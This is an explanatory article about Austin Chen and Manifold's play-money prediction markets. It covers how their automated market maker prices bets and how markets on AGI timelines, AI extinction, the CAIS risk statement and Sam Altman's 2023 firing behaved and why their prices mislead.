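# Austin Chen, Manifold and prediction markets on AI

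## Who Austin Chen is and how a Manifold market works

Austin Chen is a software engineer who founded Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, with the brothers James and Stephen Grugett in December 2021. He had previously worked at Google and the software company Streamlit. He left the Manifold team on 2 April 2024, partly because he had come to doubt that such markets could guide decisions. Since then he has worked mainly on Manifund, a charity that grew out of Manifold and passes donors' money to projects, many of them in AI safety. He also started Surplus, an incubator for software projects in AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort). He discussed the plan with Oliver Habryka of the web forum LessWrong in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

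Manifold is a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so one can read the share price as a probability. Manifold's FAQ uses the example of an election. Suppose a share that pays 1 if the Democrats win costs 0.50, and a trader thinks they have a 60% chance of winning. That trader expects each share to pay 0.60 on average, a gain of 0.10. Buying pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks the new price is too high has a reason to bet the other way. In theory the price settles where nobody expects to gain from another trade, though in practice that depends on whether enough people care to trade.

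### Play money, and questions from anyone

Prediction markets existed long before Manifold, but on most of them a small staff chose the questions and wrote strict rules for settling them. Manifold's founders, James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Chen, dropped both practices. In *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold* (2022), they announced a site where any user could post a question and later resolve it, which means deciding how it had turned out. Their example was "Will my date with [X] go well?", which only one person can answer. They argued that strict rules had pushed other sites towards questions that were easy to verify.

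They warned in the announcement that a creator could lie about the outcome and traders would have no recourse. Creators may still use their own judgment, and may settle a question at a percentage between yes and no, but moderators can now overturn a bad resolution in exceptional cases. Only moderators and staff can now cancel a market and return the stakes, which any creator could do in 2022.

Traders pay in mana (Ṁ), a play currency. New users currently start with Ṁ1,000 and can buy more, but nobody can turn mana back into cash. In an early FAQ, Manifold gave gambling law as the reason and offered instead to donate users' winnings to charity at Ṁ100 to the dollar. Scott Alexander, a blogger whose grant programme had helped to pay for Manifold, had long been sceptical of forecasting without real stakes. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) that Manifold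 and Metaculus had softened his view. Metaculus is a forecasting site where users state probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines and scores them.

The founders themselves had mixed views on play money. Their launch announcement called it "just as fun and predictive". A few months later, when Chen and his collaborators asked the FTX Future Fund for money to expand the charity scheme, they argued that prediction markets work best when people can wager something they value.

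Chen also pushed for the company to work in public. Manifold published its source code, salaries, meeting notes and letters to investors. He guessed that perhaps five devoted users read the daily notes, but he still thought they were worth publishing because users who could watch the company make decisions became more attached to it. His first hire had originally come to the company's chat room as a visitor.

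### From a bet to a probability

On a yes-or-no question, a YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it does not. Because a YES share and a NO share together always pay Ṁ1, the site can create a pair whenever someone puts in Ṁ1, without taking any risk. This lets an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, trade from a pool of shares, so a trader can bet at any hour without waiting for an opponent.

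In the simplest design, the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, and the program keeps the product y × n constant and shows n/(y+n) as the probability of YES. With 100 shares of each kind, the product is 10,000 and the probability is 50%. A trader now bets Ṁ50 on YES.

1. The program turns the Ṁ50 into 50 YES and 50 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which then holds 150 of each.
2. It pays out YES shares to the trader until the product is 10,000 again. With 150 NO shares in the pool, 10,000/150 = 66.7 YES shares must stay behind, so the trader receives 83.3.
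3. The new price is 150/(66.7 + 150), or about 69%.

The trader paid an average of Ṁ0.60 a share. If the event happens, the shares pay out Ṁ83.3, a profit of Ṁ33.3. Otherwise, the trader loses the Ṁ50.

The formula n/(y+n) follows from the rule. A very small bet of m mana on YES buys almost exactly m × (1 + y/n) shares, so each share costs n/(y+n). The quoted probability is the price of the next small fraction of a share. A trader who thinks the probability is 60% expects to gain by buying YES below that price and to lose by buying above it, so has reason to stop when the quote reaches 60%. *Designing Prediction Markets* derives the rule in the other direction, starting from the requirement that the price of the next share equal the probability and arriving at the constant product. *prediction_market*, a code library that reimplements Manifold's mechanism, also turns each bet into equal numbers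 of YES and NO shares and works from the product of the two.

How far a bet moves the price depends on liquidity, the amount of mana available to trade against. With 1,000 shares of each kind in the pool, the same Ṁ50 buys about 98 shares and moves the price only from 50% to 52.4%. Moving it to 69% would take Ṁ500.

Liquidity also affects how much a trader can gain by correcting a wrong price. In the small pool, a trader who knows that the true chance is 60% would spend about Ṁ22 to bring the price there, and would expect to gain about Ṁ2. In the large pool, the expected gain is about Ṁ20. A market with a small pool is therefore easy to move, and traders have little reason to correct it, so a striking percentage may reflect the opinion of one person who bet Ṁ50. New markets normally had small pools. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, which describes the site in 2022, a creator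 paid Ṁ100 to open a market, and the whole fee went into the pool, which gave it the same 100 shares of each kind as in the example.

Manifold uses a weighted version of this rule. The guide describes a market maker that holds constant the weighted geometric mean of the two piles, with weights set by the probability the creator chooses at the start. In symbols, y^p × n^(1−p) stays fixed, and the price is pn/(pn + (1−p)y). When p is one half, this is the simple rule. When the piles are equal, the price is p, so a creator who thinks an event unlikely can open the market at 20% with equal piles. The weighting doesn't make the price harder to move. With 100 shares of each kind and p at 0.2, a Ṁ50 bet on YES buys about 130 shares and raises the price from 20% to about 65%.

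The weight p also lets somebody subsidise a market without moving its price. In the worked example, the pool holds 66.7 YES and 150 NO shares after the bet. Adding 100 of each would lower the price from 69% to 60% under the simple formula, although nobody had learned anything new. Changing p from 0.5 to 0.6 at the same time keeps the price at 69%. A post on the site, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), confirms that yes-or-no markets still worked this way in October 2025, and criticises the lack of the same adjustment in markets with several answers.

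In 2022 the site charged a fee on each purchase, about Ṁ1.5 on the Ṁ50 bet above, and gave it to the question's creator. Traders can also leave limit orders, which are standing offers to buy at a stated price. The site fills these before it uses the pool. One user might offer Ṁ100 for YES at 25% and Ṁ280 for NO at 30%. If others take both offers, that user has paid Ṁ380 for 400 shares of each kind, which will pay Ṁ400 whether the answer is YES or NO. Large limit orders can hold a price steady even when the pool is small.

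### What the founders wanted the markets for

In the launch announcement, James Grugett argued that the site would make people accountable for their predictions. Traders stake a scarce currency, so those who turn out right have more to bet next time and those who turn out wrong have less, whereas everyone's vote in a poll always counts the same. Manifold similarly told its first investors that markets use economic incentives to draw information out of a crowd, while the alternatives rely on polls or expert judgment. The company wanted anyone, expert or not, to be able to look up a current number on a question they cared about.

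Chen was more guarded about prediction markets than his company was in its pitch. In a 2022 exchange with a forecaster who doubted that small markets could beat simpler ways of pooling opinions, he granted that scoring rules, which award points for accurate probabilities, might reward accuracy better than markets do. He thought it was harder to give people a reason to care about the points.

Manifold got its best evidence that it could attract visitors in the summer of 2023, when a team in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. For some weeks nobody could say with authority whether it was. That August, Manifold told its investors that the episode had brought 277,000 unique visitors in thirty days. Users wrote the questions, so the site had superconductor markets before the news broke widely, and the markets' changing percentages then became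 news themselves. New arrivals could bet at once because the money was not real, which also meant the company needed no regulator's approval.

All of that is evidence of reach and speed, but the main LK-99 market did poorly as a forecast. Chen wrote that it had been consistently too optimistic because newcomers from Twitter outweighed experienced traders for about a week. He bet against the newcomers and made the largest profit of anyone. He still found the price informative. About twice as many people had bet YES as NO, yet the price stayed well below 40%, so he reckoned that the doubters had staked about three times as much each. He fell back on the more modest claim that markets give a useful index of online opinion and, once they resolve, a record of whose opinion deserved weight.

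Chen later wrote that he had started out with dreams of futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by using prediction markets to forecast their effects. The launch announcement included a small version of the idea, in which you post a market on whether each option would succeed and pick the one with the best odds. The 2022 funding request applied the idea to philanthropy. A malaria charity might post markets on whether deaths would pass 600,000 that year, or whether a follow-up survey would find enough of its bednets still in use, and spend accordingly.

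In his applications, posts and comments between 2022 and 2024, Chen said little about AI markets in particular. Malaria and bednets are typical of his examples. The subject of AI came mostly from Manifold's users, as the founders did not set out to build a site about it.

### How AI became a main subject

Those users and Manifold's early funding came largely from circles where people already argued about AI. Besides Alexander's grant, the FTX Future Fund provided $1.5 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $340,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund about $200,000. These funders were all close to effective altruism and interested in risks from advanced AI. Manifold's FAQ still lists artificial intelligence as an effective altruism topic, next to charities.

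By mid-2024, after Chen had left, James Grugett counted more than 1,000 questions under the heading "AI Safety", and he defended the site partly by arguing that forecasts on all of them were valuable. The site then had over 130,000 questions, so less than 1% of them were under that heading, but AI mattered on Manifold because of who was betting on it.

Some of those people had ties to the AI labs, or said they did. Around the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in March 2023, guests at two social gatherings, one of them a Manifold party in San Francisco, claimed to be betting on the launch with private information. Insider trading is illegal on stock exchanges, but Manifold's team welcomed it, arguing that insiders bring a market the best information. One of the guests had reportedly bet everything on a particular date and lost when the launch was delayed.

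In September 2023 Manifold held Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley, California, which has returned every year since. Chen had the idea while walking around the venue at another event. He budgeted about $20,000 and lost $30,000 to $40,000. The guests included Hanson, Alexander, Kevin Roose of the New York Times, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI. Roose said afterwards that AI researchers were the first group he had seen take up this kind of betting, on questions such as the arrival year of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as a person across most tasks. During an interview with Roose, one guest took out a phone and bet that the Times would write about Manifold that year.

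Manifold told investors in October 2023 that the conference had interested important people in prediction markets but had not raised the number of daily users. Chen later recalled that sign-ups reached a record the day after Roose's article appeared. Both can be true, since a surge in sign-ups may not produce a lasting increase in daily users.

Chen set up a charity to pay out traders' winnings, and it later became Manifund. In 2023 an anonymous donor used it to give AI safety specialists, including Evan Hubinger and Dan Hendrycks, about $300,000 each to distribute as they saw fit. Chen still bets. In late 2026 he offered to bet $4,000 against $1,000 that employees of the AI company Anthropic would give more than $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong, within a year of Anthropic's stock market listing. He wrote up the terms as a Manifold market and proposed that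 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 settle any dispute about the outcome.

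## Markets on when AGI will arrive and whether AI will cause a catastrophe

Manifold's users have bet for years on when AGI will arrive, but they still disagree about what a judge would have to look for. By contrast, a judge can look up whether Anthropic's employees gave Lightcone $50,000. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, his post on quitting the company, Chen complained that wording a question so that a market can settle it takes a lot of work and loses much of what made the question interesting. The AGI markets support his point, since several have almost the same title but prices that imply dates years apart.

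### One market for each year

The user RemNi posted a yes-or-no market for each deadline from "before 2024" to "before 2048", all with the same definition of AGI. It meant an AI able in theory to do any intellectual task a person can, including learning quickly and learning from experience. Each market would resolve YES if someone created and announced such a system before the deadline.

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* listed the prices of the whole series in April 2025. Subtracting the price of "before 2026" from the price of "before 2027" gives the implied chance that AGI arrives during 2026.

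| Deadline | Price | Year that this deadline adds | Implied chance for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2026 | 5% | | |
| before 2027 | 19% | 2026 | 14% |
| before 2028 | 34% | 2027 | 15% |
| before 2029 | 52% | 2028 | 18% |
| before 2030 | 65% | 2029 | 13% |
| before 2031 | 66% | 2030 | 1% |
| before 2032 | 69% | 2031 | 3% |

The price passed 50% at "before 2029", which puts the median arrival date in late 2028. The last market in the series stood at 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that AGI arrives in 2048 or later, or never.

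The figures for single years are less reliable than the running totals. According to the table, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, the chance that it arrives in 2029 is 13/48, or 27%. If it has still not arrived a year later, the chance for 2030 is 1/35, or 3%. There is no obvious reason to expect such a drop. The single-year figures also come from subtracting one running total from the next, which magnifies small errors. On another day in early 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* showed 25% for that deadline and 50% for the next, which gives 2028 a 25% chance instead of 18%, although the "before 2029" price differed by only two points.

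Further along the series, "before 2038" stood at 79% and "before 2039" at 78%, which implied a minus 1% chance that AGI would arrive in 2038. A trader could in principle have profited from this without any opinion about AI, by buying 100 YES shares on the later deadline for about Ṁ78 and 100 NO shares on the earlier one for about Ṁ21. Together, the shares would pay at least Ṁ100 whenever AGI arrived. But the trader might have had to wait until 2038 to make Ṁ1 on Ṁ99, a return of less than 0.1% a year.

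### When the creator leaves

RemNi, who created Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, never wrote detailed criteria for the market. In the comments, RemNi promised to stay close to whatever most people meant by AGI and to link to a good list of criteria if one turned up. RemNi later deleted the account.

In spring 2025 Daniel Reeves, a user with several AI markets, asked traders on Manifold what to do about them. He suggested copying another market's criteria, which relied on a Turing test, where judges try to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Some traders objected that such a test doesn't check whether a system learns from experience. One pointed out that the big labs try to stop their models from deceiving people, so a test of deception would recognise AGI a year or two late. Others discussed cancelling the markets, which would have taken back profits traders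 had already made. Reeves disclosed that he was betting heavily on NO, and one trader wanted moderators with no stake to decide.

On 2 November 2025 a moderator, Stralor, tied the whole series to Reeves's Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. If Reeves's market rules out AGI up to a given year, RemNi's market for that year resolves NO. If AGI has arrived according to Reeves's market, the moderators still look into the details before resolving RemNi's to YES.

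Reeves based his definition on the "drop-in remote worker", an idea from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. By his definition, AGI has arrived when nearly anyone hiring for work done entirely at a computer would prefer the AI on performance alone, leaving aside legal or public-relations reasons for choosing a person. An AI that costs more than a human and works more slowly doesn't count. In April 2025 Reeves had yet to decide how skilled the AI must be. He warned people in capital letters not to trade until he had, but forty people had traded anyway.

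By early 2026 the "before 2027" price had dropped from 19% to 3%. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* had fallen from 52% to 29% some time after Stralor's ruling. Such prices usually fall somewhat as the deadline approaches and AGI hasn't arrived. One Manifold trader also suggested that excitement about OpenAI's o3 model had faded once people used later models, but then noticed that the price had started falling before o3 came out. Another thought traders had realised that moderators would now judge the outcome and would be stricter than RemNi.

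That last explanation has nothing to do with AI progress, and readers can't distinguish it from the others by looking at the price. A trader who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in time, and that the moderators have a two-in-three chance of accepting it if it does, should pay only about 20% for YES.

One account described itself as three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that had been trading on their own since 8 February 2026. It cited its inability to learn without written notes as evidence against AGI by 2027.

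### How the definition decides the date

The Turing-test market that Reeves wanted to copy is Manifold's *AGI When?*, run by the ManifoldAI account. It resolves to the year an AI passes a "high quality, adversarial" Turing test, and it sets the large countdown clock on the site's AI page. Its criteria refer to a Metaculus question and to a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The Metaculus version requires judges with PhD-level knowledge of AI, human contestants with PhD-level knowledge of a science, and interviews of at least two hours each.

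In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges had picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. By that measure an AI had passed a Turing test, and one trader on Manifold bet because of the result. But the conversations lasted five minutes and the judges were not experts. Another trader, who had tried the test online, observed that judges who are wrong 73% of the time would do better by tossing a coin. The study didn't settle the market, though it could have settled one with less strict wording.

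A different market, Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, did settle. Its creator drew up a personal list of tasks and promised to resolve the question once a single AI could do most of them. The answer "before 2026" resolved YES on 11 November 2025. Yet a few months later, traders in another market gave AGI a 3% chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

The stricter test also depends on somebody holding it, and traders knew of none scheduled apart from one that might take place in 2029 for the Kurzweil wager. A lab would also have to build a model that would insist it is human. In early 2026 one trader sold all their shares for these reasons, expecting the official result to come years after an AI was capable of passing.

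The clock is easy to misread because it shows the average of the possible years, weighted by their prices, rather than the median. It showed 2031 in about April 2025, according to Manifold, and 2036 and 2038 at different times in early 2026. When it showed 2031, a trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier. Moving 10% of the probability from 2029 to 2049 makes the average two years later but may not change the median. The last option covers 2049 and all later years, so the clock counts an arrival in 2150 as if it came in 2049.

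Manifold user Scrooge McDuck tried to avoid choosing a definition of AGI by creating the market *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* McDuck promised to ask users every January whether AGI had existed the year before, and to settle on the first year for which more than half said yes. This lets the definition follow common usage, but voters may also hold shares and can vote for whichever answer pays them. In early 2025 the market had only five traders and Ṁ143 of bets, and the leading price, 17% for 2025, matched a single standing order for Ṁ55. By then McDuck was away from the site, and another user had to run the poll.

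### Manifold beside other sites

Late in 2025 Rocket Drew reported in The Information, a technology news site, that Manifold's traders gave even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036. That was about eight years later than the median in RemNi's series the previous spring. Drew didn't name the market. If the year came from the ManifoldAI clock, it was an average, and the median may have been several years earlier. In June 2026 Manifold's market on whether an AI would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test by the end of 2029 had 985 traders and stood at 54%.

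Metaculus uses another definition of AGI. Its main question requires a single system that can pass the long Turing test, assemble a model car from the instructions and do well on two written exams, one of them in programming. In early 2026 the median forecast was October 2032, according to a Manifold market's background notes. The robotics requirement makes that date later than it would be for an AI that only has to work at a computer.

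Traders use real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets. Drew reported prices there of 11% to 15% that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026, several times RemNi's 3% for any lab by the end of that year. But a company can announce AGI without having it. Manifold's users also bet play money on announcements, in *AI singularity props*, and priced each of four labs at 10% to 12% in early 2026. Play-money and real-money prices were thus similar when the questions were similar, which suggests that the wording accounts for much of the gap between sites.

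### A bet nobody can collect

One trader on RemNi's 2027 market thought the only reasonable bet was NO, since nobody would be left to enjoy the mana after AGI. The research group AI Impacts raised the same difficulty in *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* in January 2024, writing that a market cannot reward people for correctly predicting something that stops it from paying them. If enough traders fear that AGI will kill them, the market's price will be too low.

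The difficulty is much worse for markets on extinction itself. Suppose that extinction by 2100 trades at 10%. A hundred YES shares cost Ṁ10 and pay Ṁ100 only if everyone is dead, so they are worthless even to someone certain of extinction. A hundred NO shares cost Ṁ90 and pay Ṁ100 in 2100. A trader who bought them in 2026 would earn about 0.14% a year. One active trader who commented on Manifold's loan rules in January 2026 had been making about Ṁ4,000 a month, or 3%, on a net worth of Ṁ121,000.

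A trader who is sure humanity will survive but wants a return of r a year will pay at most 1/(1+r)^T for a NO share that pays 1 after T years. That trader won't bet against extinction if the market puts its probability below 1 − 1/(1+r)^T. For a 5% return over 74 years, that limit is 97%. James Dillard's Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 had 814 traders and stood at 14% in June 2026. Even if every trader had thought the risk was zero, few would have had a good reason to bet the price down.

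Shorter deadlines leave less room for error. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), written by a developer at a rival play-money site, describes a Manifold market that put AI extinction before 2030 at 30% about a year earlier. NO shares at that price would have earned roughly 6% a year, far less than a good Manifold trader expects. The developer also points out that at a price of 2%, the NO side has to stake about fifty times as much as the YES side, so a few enthusiasts can offset much larger bets by sceptics.

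Some of these prices contradict each other. A commenter on Manifold noticed that extinction before 2030 from any cause was trading below extinction by AI alone, and blamed the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general event that includes it. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* concluded that extinction markets behave like opinion polls. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called them "mana-weighted polls", in which users with more mana have more votes. These markets do show what some engaged people are willing to bet small amounts on, but without a worthwhile reward for being right, they lose the advantage over polls that James Grugett claimed for markets.

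Eliezer Yudkowsky found a version of the question on which traders could collect their winnings. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* assumes that things go well and offers fifteen explanations. Some time after July 2025, the favourite, at 17%, was that something simple just works, such as training an AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being kind. The next two were that making AI safe is easier than Yudkowsky expects, at 15%, and that people get AI to do the safety research, at 13%. The percentages add up to about 100 because they all assume a good outcome, so they don't measure how likely that outcome is.

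Yudkowsky warned readers that people tend to find an outcome more probable when somebody splits it into many ways it could happen. He had listed fifteen ways for things to go well and none for them to go badly. As a joke, he made the warning one of the answers, and it traded at 3%, above a serious answer in which rival AIs keep one another in check. Small percentages on this market therefore mean very little. The market closes in 2200, and to settle it somebody would have to judge whether the world had achieved at least 20% of the value it could have had.

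### What might make the prices better

In June 2022, one of Manifold's founders conceded in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that long-term markets can be inaccurate, because it isn't worth anyone's while to tie up money for ten years. The founder mentioned loans as a possible fix.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes one version of the loans Manifold introduced. The site lent traders 1% of their remaining stake every day without interest, and they repaid it when the market resolved. After a year, a trader had 97% of the stake back to use elsewhere. This frees most of the locked-up stake, but the Ṁ10 profit from the NO bet above still doesn't arrive until 2100. The essay shows that a fair bet always loses value under such loans if the trader prefers mana now to mana later, and argues that the site should pay interest on bets instead.

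In January 2026, long after Chen had left, the company introduced extra loans at 0.03% a day, about 11% a year, and began paying interest of 5% a year on open bets (*New financial system*, 2026). Borrowing at 11% to earn 0.14% makes no sense, so the interest payments mattered more for long bets. The company soon withdrew the interest, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. It also capped each user's total loans, and traders complained that a cap without interest pushed them towards short-term questions. Interest might not have been enough to encourage long bets anyway. A Manifold user argued that good traders compare a long bet with the other bets they could make, and interest doesn't change that comparison.

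Another approach is to bet on a smaller disaster that people would survive. Scrooge McDuck set up markets on lower death tolls from AI, reasoning that wars and plagues follow a fairly regular curve in which larger disasters are rarer, so the odds of middling ones can help estimate the odds of the worst. That works only if AI disasters follow such a curve, and many of the people most worried about extinction expect very little warning before it. Manifold's small market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% when Yudkowsky replied there that in most such cases AI would kill everyone, which would leave only a narrow set of cases where the bet could pay out. McDuck also hadn't decided whether to count a pandemic from a germ that a laboratory had designed with AI.

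Two people can avoid the payout problem by settling the bet in reverse. The sceptic pays at once, and the believer pays back a larger sum if the feared event hasn't happened by an agreed date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AGI soon, took $1,000 on these terms and agreed to return $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030. The believer can spend the money while it is still possible, but the sceptic has to trust the believer to repay years later, which is hard to arrange between strangers on a website. It is also hard to infer much about the believer's views from the terms, since 10% above inflation over several years is reasonable interest on an ordinary loan.

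## Markets on AI laboratories: the extinction statement and the OpenAI board crisis

Markets on what an AI laboratory will do in the next few weeks avoid most of the problems of markets on AGI and extinction, because they close soon and the outcome is usually a public event that anyone can check. But somebody often knows the answer in advance and may be betting on it.

### The statement on extinction

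On 20 May 2023 a Manifold user called Quinesweeper posted three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Quinesweeper knew one was in preparation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit run by Dan Hendrycks, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and his counterparts at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

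The May market opened at 50%. Traders who knew of no planned statement bid it down to 10%, a reasonable price for a major statement within eleven days. A user called Firstuserhere kept buying YES in bets of about Ṁ300 ($3), and liquidity was so low that each bet made the price jump. When Quinesweeper started buying too, some traders suspected inside knowledge. Others feared that a new user planned to resolve the market dishonestly, until Manifold's team promised to correct any false resolution.

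More insiders soon joined. A user called Hyperion had seen the text, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two others on 23 May. All three bet heavily. Firstuserhere at first only suspected that a statement was coming, and truthfully denied having inside information. After former colleagues confirmed the release date, Firstuserhere stopped commenting and kept buying through large limit orders. Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying shares cheaply. They also filled the comments with jokes, which convinced some traders that people were buying YES for fun.

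The price therefore settled near 50%, where the market had started. Someone who saw only the percentage couldn't tell whether nobody knew anything or several people knew the date and were hiding it. Traders who watched the buyers learned more. Jack, one of the site's best forecasters, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. He noticed that Firstuserhere would pay up to 90% in the June and July markets but usually only 30% to 40% in the May one, and concluded that a statement was coming at an uncertain date. He bet NO on May and YES on the later deadlines. On 29 May he put the chance of a May release at 55%, and the statement came out the next day.

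CAIS had meanwhile asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. Quinesweeper sold the YES shares and asked Manifold on 23 May whether it deleted markets at an organisation's request. Chen replied that Manifold had no policy of deleting markets over information security. The team suggested quieter measures, such as hiding comments, but warned that these might also attract attention. Quinesweeper hid comments, removed the market from public listings and stopped using a real name as a username. Users began sharing the link because they found all this so odd.

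Hendrycks said afterwards that the market had created an unnecessary risk. CAIS needed time to prepare its media work, and an early leak might have forced it to publish without even a press release. He granted that the market could help people judge whether a letter was coming, but thought a botched release would have left the public worse informed overall. A leak was quite possible, since Google had indexed the statement by mistake and a determined trader could have found it.

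Manifold's staff replied that CAIS had never contacted them directly, and that they learned who was behind the request only after publication. They also thought that deleting a market, which they had never done, would have drawn more attention to it. A staff member later apologised to CAIS on the team's behalf, but expected Manifold to keep refusing such requests for the time being. The staff member was also fascinated that several outsiders had worked out one to two weeks early that the statement was coming.

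Those outsiders seem to have had no use for the knowledge except to win mana. A low price on such a market might normally prompt someone to write a statement, but the staff member conceded that this couldn't apply when the market's creator knew one existed. A reader who worked in law also objected that people share less with one another after a leak. One signatory, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, profited without leaking anything. She stayed up until the statement's web page went live, and her buying then raised the price from 59% to 92%, about twenty minutes before CAIS announced the statement on Twitter.

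### Model releases and product launches

Hyperion concluded that insiders trade heavily in many of Manifold's AI markets. A sudden price rise in a market on whether a model will be released by Friday may therefore be good evidence that a launch is near. A flat price is weaker evidence that nothing is coming, because the people who know may not be betting or may be hiding their bets. Insiders can also be wrong about the date, as was the party guest who lost everything betting on GPT-4's launch.

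Manifold's team welcomed trading by insiders, but some real-money markets forbid it. Solflare's 2026 contract, *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year*, bars anyone who holds important non-public information. It also bars employees of OpenAI and Bloomberg, the companies whose announcements settle it. The rule makes the bet fairer for outsiders, but if people obey it, the price reflects less of what insiders know.

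Laboratory news can also be hard to judge. In Manifold's *OpenAI DevDay predictions*, 104 traders bet on what OpenAI would announce at its first developer conference on 6 November 2023. The market covered only one day, and some answers, such as the release of GPT-4 Turbo, were easy to settle, but others were harder. One answer predicted "full access to a model", and a trader pointed out that OpenAI had announced a new version of Whisper, its speech recognition system, whose weights it usually published. The answer resolved YES, although a trader could have taken "model" to mean a large language model and bet NO. Firstuserhere, who was settling the answers, had missed part of the event and asked traders for help, then asked Manifold's administrators to reverse some decisions because the conference wasn't over.

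### Altman's firing and return

Eleven days after that conference, on Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Robison reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023). A Manifold market on whether he would keep his job had been open since September. Its price was steady until it collapsed on the day of the dismissal, so the market gave no warning. The market's chart in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) seemed to show a slow decline from October, as if traders had sensed trouble, but Scott Alexander warned his readers that this was probably a display bug.

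A few people could have bet on Altman's removal with inside knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, testified in May 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters. He had also discussed it with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, he confirmed sending a 52-page memo to the board's independent directors. The group that knew was much smaller than the one that knew about the CAIS statement, and its members would have risked far more by betting than they could win in mana. Unless one of them bet, the market price could not reflect what they knew.

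The markets reacted quickly once the news was public. On Saturday, Manifold's traders thought Altman probably wouldn't return within a year and would found another company. Later that weekend, amid reports of talks, they gave him a 50% chance of returning. On Sunday Murati, now the interim chief executive, was planning to rehire Altman, according to Robison's *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (2023). The board chose Shear instead. CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) reported that Altman's return by the end of the year then traded at 10% on Polymarket. Early on Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and Fortune (2023) wrote that the saga seemed to be over.

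It wasn't, because most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* followed the price through Monday. The price touched 18% by midday, recovered to about 50% in the afternoon, and reached 55% after Bloomberg reported intensive negotiations, all within 24 hours of the 10% quote. Polymarket's traders gave Shear a 68% chance of being in charge at the end of the week. The two prices are consistent even though they add up to more than 100%, because Altman had until 31 December to return.

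Gutierrez and O'Malley noted in *Betting on Sam Altman* that the chance of Altman's return on Kalshi rose from 59% on Tuesday morning to 78% in the late afternoon. OpenAI then announced an agreement in principle for him to come back under a new board, as Willison (2023) recorded on 22 November. Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024* (2023) closed that morning and resolved to Altman.

A Polymarket share in Altman's return that cost 10 cents on Monday paid a dollar. The price may still have been right, since events priced at 10% should happen one time in ten. But the big moves came after news reports, so the prices were mainly useful for judging how much the latest report mattered. Struct, which tracks prediction-market contracts, counted only 225 traders, who placed $367,000 of bets over the contract's whole life.

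Manifold's traders went through the same swings. One bought YES at 11% in *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*, which asked about the end of 2024. At another point a trader wondered why the price was so high and whether there was news of a return. Another thought it was worth losing a few mana on NO to find out who OpenAI's insiders were, though the YES buyers may just have been optimistic. The market had 633 traders and stood at 93% in September 2024, and Altman was still CEO at the end of that year. In March 2026 Manifold's traders put the chance of his stepping aside during 2026 at 13%, close to the 16% on Solflare's contract.

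### Betting on the reason

The board's explanation was so vague that Manifold's users opened markets on why it had fired Altman. They had traded Ṁ1.7 million on the biggest one by early December. Astral Codex Ten used it as an example of how hard such questions are to design. Anyone could add an answer, and users added many that overlapped, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". The creator promised to resolve every true answer YES, so the percentages didn't have to add up to 100, and three answers at 60% could all describe the same reason.

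The promise also rewarded vagueness, because a vaguer answer is more likely to be true. Somebody therefore submitted the board's own phrase about Altman not being consistently candid, which the creator disqualified because it explained nothing. By December, one of the leading answers was that the public would never know. The others all gave roughly the same explanation, that the directors believed Altman was manipulating them to get rid of Helen Toner, a board member who had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

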